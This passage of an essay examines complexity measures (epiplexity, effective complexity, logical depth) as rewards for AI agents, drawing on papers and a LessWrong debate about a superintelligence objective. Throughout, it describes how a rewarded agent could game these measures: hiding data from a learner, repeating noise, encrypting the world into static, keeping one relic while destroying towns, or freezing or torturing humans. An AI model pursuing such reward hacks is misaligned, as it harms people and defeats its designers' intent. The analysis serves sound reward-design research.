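If the descriptions are programs and the command to print the bits that follow takes 20 bits, then at least about one program in $2^{20}$ prints static. An observer who treats all static alike therefore gives it at most about 20 bits, whether it comes from coins or a pseudorandom generator. The blank grid and the checkerboard score a few dozen bits because they have short programs. The town scores about 3,000 bits for an observer who tells every town apart, but if most 3,000-bit files unpack into towns, it scores only a few dozen for an observer who treats all towns alike.

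This measure gives the ranking that advocates of complexity rewards want, as long as the observer is a person who knows towns well and ignores static. It is less clear what happens when an agent tries to raise the score, since the agent would look for random things that the observer can tell apart. It could cover the walls with barcodes of random numbers, which look alike to a pedestrian but all differ to a scanner. It could also give the observer a better memory. If the observer is a computer that stores every cell, no two screens of static are equivalent, and the measure becomes roughly Kolmogorov complexity again.

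### What a learner with limited computing power can extract

Epiplexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* introduced in January 2026, replaces the human observer with a limit on computing time. Let $X$ be random data, usually a whole dataset, and let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that can calculate probabilities for such data, and draw samples, within time $T$. The best program minimizes the length of a two-part description:

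$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}.$$

Epiplexity is the length of the best program, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$. The remaining term, $\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data stays unpredictable.

If every grid in a dataset of a million is blank or a checkerboard, a tiny program predicts them all. If the grids are fresh coin flips, the best program treats every grid as equally likely, and it is also tiny. If a good pseudorandom generator produces each grid from a different secret seed, that same program is almost the best available, because no fast program can exploit the generator without the seeds. The paper proves that the epiplexity of such data exceeds a constant by at most a negligible amount. Both kinds of gray static therefore score low, unlike under Kolmogorov complexity. If the grids show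 a million different towns, the best program is longer because it contains whatever rules about streets and houses are worth learning.

Nobody can search through all programs, so the paper's two estimates use trained neural networks instead. The simpler one takes the network's prediction error on each piece of data when it was trained on that piece, subtracts the error the network would make on it at the end of training, and adds up the differences. On a graph of prediction error over the course of training, this sum is the area between the curve and its final level. The area is small for static, because the error never falls, and for trivial data, because the error falls at once.

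In a test on elementary cellular automata, the rules ranked as expected. The networks were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15, which produces regular stripes, gave little epiplexity and little unpredictability. The chaotic rule 30 gave maximal unpredictability and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54, which produces localized structures, gave high epiplexity and moderate unpredictability. Among natural data, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small color pictures. Over 99% of the information in the pictures was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values.

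In another of the paper's experiments, the team hid a few cells of the starting row from a network predicting rule 30. The network had to learn to infer the missing cells, and the epiplexity rose. Networks predicting rule 54 at first learned more about its moving patterns as their computing budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, simulating the rule step by step worked better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly because the rule is very short. An agent rewarded for epiplexity could therefore gain by hiding information from the learner, and it could lose reward when the learner became more capable.

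An agent can also inflate the practical estimate by repeating noise. Suppose it shows a network the same screen of static over and over. At first the network needs about 1 bit to encode each cell, but after it has memorized the screen, it needs nearly zero. The area under the curve is then at least about 10,000 bits for that one screen. The formal definition need not give this high score, because a short program that draws one random grid and repeats it describes the data about as well as a long program that stores the grid. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that the estimate assumes unseen data, and they avoid repeating data for this reason. An agent rewarded by the estimate would have no reason to avoid repetition if it controlled what the network sees.

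### A text generator rewarded for epiplexity

Su and colleagues also used epiplexity as a reward in an experiment. They began with two copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One copy, the generator, wrote batches of text, and the other, the learner, trained on them. The generator's reward after each batch was a form of learning progress, the drop in the learner's prediction error on all the text generated so far, including that batch.

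For comparison, the team rewarded one generator for text that was easy to predict and another only for the learner's progress on the current batch. They measured the perplexity of the generated text under the original GPT-2, which is roughly the number of equally likely choices for each token. They also counted how often four-token sequences recurred within a sample.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repeated four-token runs |
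|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 25.4 | 3.4% |
| Generator without further training | 63.1 | 1.6% |
| Reward for epiplexity | 58.2 | 0.7% |
| Reward for easy prediction | 5.8 | 46.8% |
| Reward for progress on the current batch | 169.7 | 0.2% |

The generator rewarded for easy prediction repeated itself, and the one rewarded on the current batch alone drifted toward noise. The generator rewarded for epiplexity did neither, which is good evidence that such a reward can avoid both extremes, at least over 60,000 steps with a small model.

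The evidence that the reward made the text richer is weaker. The generator changed little, and a learner trained on its text predicted real web text slightly worse than one trained on text from the unchanged generator. On language-understanding tests the learners averaged 76.7 and 76.0 points, a difference that Su and colleagues consider small next to the variation between runs. When both models started with random weights instead of GPT-2's, the method brought essentially no improvement. The text seems to have made sense mostly because of what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing.

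### Learnable structure and valuable structure

Even a perfect measure of learnable structure doesn't show which structure matters. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) tested this with artificial sequences. Each had a long background of templates and a short ending, and the task was to judge whether two symbols in the ending came from the same group. One dataset had an elaborate, highly regular background, but only 10% of its endings followed the grouping rule. The other had a simpler background, and 95% of its endings did.

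A score meant to reflect the total structure learned ranked the first dataset higher in all three runs. Yet a network trained on the second dataset did better at the task in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and about equally well in the third. The score Li used essentially measures how well the network predicts its data, so it would also favor blank data and is much cruder than epiplexity. The experiment still illustrates how a large amount of irrelevant regularity can outweigh a small amount that the task needs.

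*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves a similar point about a formula that approximates epiplexity closely enough to train image networks. Let $t$, $a$ and $b$ be three independent coin flips. One network reports $t$ and $a$, and another reports $a$ and $b$. If someone wants to know $t$, the first network always provides the answer and the second is no better than guessing. Yet for an observer who sees all three flips, the formula gives both networks the same score, because nothing in it identifies $t$ as the flip that matters.

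Reordering the same data can change its epiplexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* compared two formats for the same chess games and found higher epiplexity when the final position came before the moves, because the network had to infer how the game could have reached that position. Networks trained on this format were also better at judging who was winning in new positions, so the extra structure was useful. But an agent rewarded for epiplexity could increase its reward by reordering existing game records this way, without adding any games. If text still ranks above pictures when both are seen through a camera, the agent would also have a reason to replace scenery with printed text.

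People also care about particular things, and measures that separate rules from incidental detail exclude most of what makes a thing particular. Suppose the rules for streets and houses take 200 bits, and the other 2,800 bits record how this town happened to turn out. If an agent demolished the town and built another at random by the same rules, the new town's effective complexity would still be 200 bits, because only the rules count toward it. Replacing every town in a dataset of a million this way would also leave the dataset's epiplexity about the same. An agent rewarded by either measure would therefore have no reason to preserve the existing town.

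## Logical depth, which scores the computation behind an object

Sophistication, effective complexity and epiplexity all measure an object in bits. Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which uses computing time instead. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he argues that organized things in nature share one feature, "the internal evidence they contain of a nontrivial causal history". Logical depth is meant to capture the length of that history in computational steps.

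Bennett treats the programs that print an object as rival explanations of it. The shortest program makes the fewest assumptions, so it is the most plausible explanation, and its running time is the length of the most plausible history. The definition in *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and Wigner’s Friend* (Bennett, 2018) also admits programs that are not quite the shortest:

$$D_s(x) = \min\{T(p) : U(p) = x,\; |p| - K(p) < s\}.$$

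Here $U(p) = x$ means that the program $p$ prints $x$, $T(p)$ is the number of steps it takes, $|p|$ is its length, and $K(p)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity. The depth of $x$ is the running time of the fastest program for $x$ that cannot be compressed by $s$ bits or more. A common variant instead allows any program at most $s$ bits longer than the shortest program for $x$.

The number $s$ is the significance level. Without it, a one-bit difference in program length could determine an object's depth. Suppose the shortest program for a grid has 2,000 bits and runs for a thousand years, while another has 2,001 bits and finishes in a second. The one-bit difference is very weak evidence that the grid had a long history, because if coin flips supplied the computer's program, the slow program would be only twice as likely to come up as the fast one. If the fast program could be shortened by 100 bits,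 its output would be $2^{100}$ times more likely to come from the shortened version than from the original. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett compares $s$ to the confidence level of a statistical test of the hypothesis that the object arose quickly.

### Shallow and deep grids

A blank grid is shallow because a short loop prints it at once. A grid of coin flips is also shallow, because its shortest program is essentially a print command followed by the 10,000 bits, and that finishes at once too. Mixtures of the two are shallow as well. The half-static, half-blank grid that scores highest on a measure peaking between order and disorder takes no longer to print than either half alone.

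A deep grid needs a short description that is slow to carry out and has no fast substitute of similar length. *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, gives an example that fits the grid. Each cell corresponds to one of 10,000 logic puzzles and is black if that puzzle has a solution. A short program can generate the puzzles and solve them by trying every possibility. If the puzzles are hard enough that no fast method exists, a fast program has to store most of the answers, which makes it thousands of bits longer than necessary. The definition excludes such a program, so the grid's depth is the running time of the search.

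Computer scientists have not proved that such puzzles lack a fast method. Bennett describes how to construct a string that is provably deep. A program runs every possible computation for up to $2^N$ steps, then prints the first $N$-bit string that random programs would be very unlikely to produce in that time. For the 10,000-cell world, the string has a depth of $2^{10{,}000}$ steps at a significance of nearly 5,000 bits, but the program would take far too long for anyone to run.

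| State | Kolmogorov complexity in bits | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or checkerboard | a few dozen | shallow |
| Coin flips | at least 9,990 in over 99.9% of cases | shallow |
| Pseudorandom pattern from a fast generator | at most about 1,130 | shallow |
| Answers to 10,000 hard puzzles | the length of a short program | deep, if no fast method exists |
| Town plan | at most about 3,000 plus overhead | depends on whether a much shorter program exists |

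If nobody could shorten the town's 3,000-bit file by more than a few bits, then unpacking the file counts as the town's most plausible history, and the town is as shallow as static. The town is deep only if some much shorter program produces it through a longer computation, for instance by simulating how the town grew. Bennett expects living things and their products to be deep in this way. He considers a fossil deep because it is plausible only as a byproduct of a long evolution, and an old rock shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its aging. These are judgments about plausible histories, since he has not calculated the depth of a fossil.

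### The slow growth law

Bennett proved that a fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except by a very unlikely accident. He calls this the slow growth law.

Suppose a program prints the starting grid in a million steps and can't be shortened by more than 10 bits. A 100-bit rule then turns that grid into a new one in another million steps, so the program and rule together print the new grid in about two million steps. If the new grid had a depth of a billion steps at a significance of 300 bits, every program that prints it in fewer than a billion steps could be shortened by at least 300 bits. But the combined program can be shortened by at most 110 bits, apart from small overheads, because the rule is only 100 bits long and the starting program can be shortened by at most 10, so the new grid can't be that deep.

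The argument hardly changes if the process uses coin flips. With 10,000 flips, the combined program has to contain their results, so the missing 190 bits of savings would have to come from compressing those results. Because there are so few short programs, fair coin flips can be compressed that much with a probability of only about $2^{-190}$.

Under entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, an agent could gain thousands of bits by flipping coins, or vastly more by opening a valve or boiling a kettle, but none of these makes a shallow object deep. To gain depth, the agent has to run a long computation or find something that already contains the result of one. The law holds only up to a polynomial in the running time, because one computer may need, say, the square of the number of steps another needs, but noise still can't replace the long computation.

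Depth also falls when disorder destroys the evidence of a history. In the discussion after his talk, Bennett said that bacteria are probably still quite deep just after they die and become shallow once they have decayed into substances such as carbon dioxide and water. He makes a similar argument about a reversible cellular automaton that starts from a simple row, whose depth at first grows with its age. After an extremely long run, a program that retraced the history would have to include the exact number of steps, which takes about as many bits as the row itself. Printing the row directly is then just as plausible an origin and much faster, so the depth falls.

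An agent can still exploit this measure through encryption. Bennett points out that encrypting a deep string with a key made of coin flips produces a ciphertext that is almost certainly shallow, as is the key, but the two together are deep. An agent that encrypts a deep town and stores the key within the measured state therefore preserves the depth score while turning the town into random noise.

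It could also keep one small piece and scramble the rest. Copying a deep object, or padding it with zeros or random digits, barely changes its depth. Bennett says that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of life's long history. At a conference, he held up a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside and suggested that it made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer.

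This is reasonable for a measure of evidence, because a single relic can establish that a civilization existed, but it is a serious defect in a reward. An agent rewarded for the depth of the whole world could keep a museum, or perhaps one pull-tab, and lose little reward by destroying everything else. Bennett remarked that deep objects contaminate their surroundings so readily that "not much depth is ever destroyed".

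### Depth as a basis for ethics

Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, considered using depth as a measure of good that does not put humans at the center. By this measure, a good deed builds something hard to replace. He liked that it gives value to literature, ecosystems, species and complex emotions, and that it makes destroying the last copy of a good book especially bad. One problem he raised is that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. He answered that one should average over the consequences, since Hiroshima lost a great many private thoughts and relationships within seconds. He also wanted many people's happiness to be worth far more than many copies of one book, and suggested that people's experiences scarcely overlap. When an audience member asked whether each tree is unique too, he replied that the individuality of experience fades somewhere below humans and above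 bacteria, a point the formula does not determine.

Delahaye and Vidal developed the idea into a full proposal for an ethics that any agent could adopt, including a robot or an extraterrestrial, and that could value any physical object. They reject Kolmogorov complexity because random strings have the most of it, and randomness is the opposite of what they call organized complexity. They instead use the simplest form of logical depth, which is the running time of the shortest program that produces the object. They derive three imperatives from this measure: to preserve organized complexity, to augment it, and to recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it.

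They illustrate the third imperative with a composer. Writing a piece adds organized complexity, recording it makes the piece less likely to disappear, and founding a music library protects the recording. Helping a government fund libraries supports such libraries in turn. A library's security system has little depth itself but is valuable because of what it protects. Earth's climate is similarly valuable because living things depend on it. Killing a person is wrong because each person is a unique product of genes, learning and experience. Endangered species deserve special care because nobody could recover their complexity after extinction.

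Destruction poses a difficulty because people have to throw some things away. Delahaye and Vidal answer that the seriousness of destroying something depends on what else exists, so burning one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than burning the last one. They add that spare copies can still be worth keeping because they give more people something to build on. If data are easy to regenerate, deleting them may be right. Tables of prime numbers were worth publishing in the nineteenth century, but a computer can now produce the primes on demand.

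The treatment of copies also depends on how one adds up depth. For two identical books $C_1$ and $C_2$,

$$D(C_1 + C_2) \approx D(C_1) < D(C_1) + D(C_2),$$

where the left side is the depth of the pair taken together. If an agent maximizes the depth of the whole, the second copy adds almost nothing. If it maximizes the sum over separate parts, it can double its reward by printing the book again, and a million copies would earn a million times as much. Delahaye and Vidal also consider raising the depth of the shallowest part, raising that of the deepest part, and maximizing the product of all the depths. They leave the choice open, and note that an ethics of happiness has to choose between totals, averages and minimums too. That is a fair defense of their theory, but a designer can't leave the choice open, because it determines whether the agent keeps one specimen or fills the world with duplicates.

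Other answers rely on values from outside the measure. Applied strictly, the measure would seem to rank a genius above an average person. Delahaye and Vidal avoid this by giving everyone equal rights, which they consider most compatible with democracy and social efficiency. They accept that their theory would rank totalitarian societies higher if those societies turned out to be better at preserving and creating organized complexity, though they expect the opposite. An agent rewarded only for depth would lack the other convictions that a person can weigh against such conclusions.

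### An objective for a superintelligence

The LessWrong post applied depth to AI directly. Its author had just attended a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and wanted an objective that would stop an all-powerful machine from ending human history. Maximizing the depth of the universe would not do, because the machine might turn everyone into better computers. The author therefore used relative depth. Let $u$ be a description of the universe at some future time and $h$ a description of humanity now. Then $D(u/h)$ is the time needed to compute $u$ when the program is given $h$ for free, and the machine should maximize

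$$f(u) = \frac{D(u/h)}{D(u)}.$$

The commenter Manfred asked why such a future should contain living humans, since the machine could overwrite a brain with a puzzle solver or make its neurons fire in a pattern that encodes the running times of computer programs. The author replied that a fast solver would lower the score by raising $D(u)$, which is in the denominator. Manfred then suggested a world in which people serve as the moving parts of a giant computer. The author answered that humanity would contribute nothing special to that computer's results, unlike in a world where everyone makes art about the human condition. While writing this reply, the author began to wonder whether the mathematics matched the intention.

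If a solver replaces everyone and works on unrelated puzzles, knowing human history $h$ doesn't speed up the calculation of $u$, so the ratio $D(u/h)/D(u)$ is 1. If human history continues, knowing $h$ shortens the calculation and the ratio is lower. The table gives invented depths in arbitrary units, with human history so far at 400.

| Future | $D(u)$ | $D(u/h)$ | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
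| Human history continues | 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 | 400 |
| A solver replaces everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything is blank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long computation, encrypted with $h$ | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −999 |
| Only a record of $h$ remains | 400 | 1 | 0.0025 | 399 |

Manfred's most damaging objection is that the machine could use the random detail in human history as an encryption key. If it ran a long computation, encrypted the result with that detail and erased everything else, this encrypted future would be shallow on its own but deep relative to $h$. A formula built on logical depth would then give its highest score to a world that looks like static.

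The author agreed that there was "something seriously wrong with the formulas", tried another version during the discussion, and settled on a difference in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*:

$$g(u) = D(u) - D(u/h).$$

This measures how much of the universe's depth comes from humanity, and it gives zero to the solver and the blank world. But it gives little reward for a continuing history. Under the original assumption that relative depth is at least about $D(u) - D(h)$, $g$ can't go much above $D(h)$, so a machine that stores a description of humanity already gets nearly the maximum score.

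Commenters reached similar conclusions. One predicted that the machine would repeatedly feed $h$ into a scrambling function and fill the universe with the output. Another imagined the machine keeping people in stasis while it superheated the moon. The author correctly replied that entropy is not depth, so heating the moon would achieve nothing, but conceded that freezing humanity and covering other matter with self-copying fractal machinery would score higher. A third asked why the machine should not simply be ordered to keep $h$ in existence, since the proposal depended almost entirely on the description of humanity. The author hoped to avoid having to define what is essential about people by putting everything that might matter into $h$. That makes $h$ easier to write, but it gives the machine no reason to prefer living people to a complete file about them.

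In the first discussion, a commenter had also asked whether the formula could distinguish a future in which they stub a toe from one in which they don't. The author answered that the aim was only to prevent extinction. The same commenter pointed out that people might produce the most depth when pain makes them think frantically, in which case the machine would create many people and torture them.

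### Paying an agent for depth

No program can compute logical depth, and it is harder to bound than Kolmogorov complexity. Compressing an object gives an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity, but proving that the object is shallow requires showing that a fast program for it can't be shortened much, which is impossible in general. A designer looking at a screen of static therefore can't rule out that a short program ran for centuries to produce it. Bennett notes that deep objects can be proved deep, but only with exponential effort.

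Another problem is that a slight change in the significance level can drastically change an object's depth, as Antunes and co-workers show. Two designers who chose levels of 100 and 101 bits could therefore reward very different worlds.

Delahaye and Vidal hope for practical approximations of logical depth, like those that compressors provide for Kolmogorov complexity. They cite a few early attempts, but there is no agreed method. One simple approximation is the time a decompressor takes to unpack the object's compressed file. With gzip, this time is a poor guide to the object's history, because gzip's designers made it fast on every kind of data. A slower decompressor that could run arbitrary programs would come closer to the definition, but an agent could then supply programs that waste time. The reward's designer would have to check that no faster program of similar length existed.

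Rewarding depth would encourage pointless work even if depth could be measured exactly. Delahaye and Vidal cite Bitcoin's public record of transactions as very deep, and treat this as a link between depth and value. Computers extend that record by searching for numbers that pass an arbitrary test. A very short description of the record could omit the winning numbers, but recovering them would require repeating the search, which is why the record is deep. The search makes the record hard to forge, but an agent rewarded for depth could run similar searches forever with no transactions to protect.

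An agent with little computing power would have a reason to keep some product of evolution or culture, because it could not quickly make anything as deep. A more powerful agent could clear the town and use the grid to record whether each of 10,000 hard puzzles has a solution. If about half of them do and the answers follow no visible pattern, the grid would look like coin flips to a passerby.
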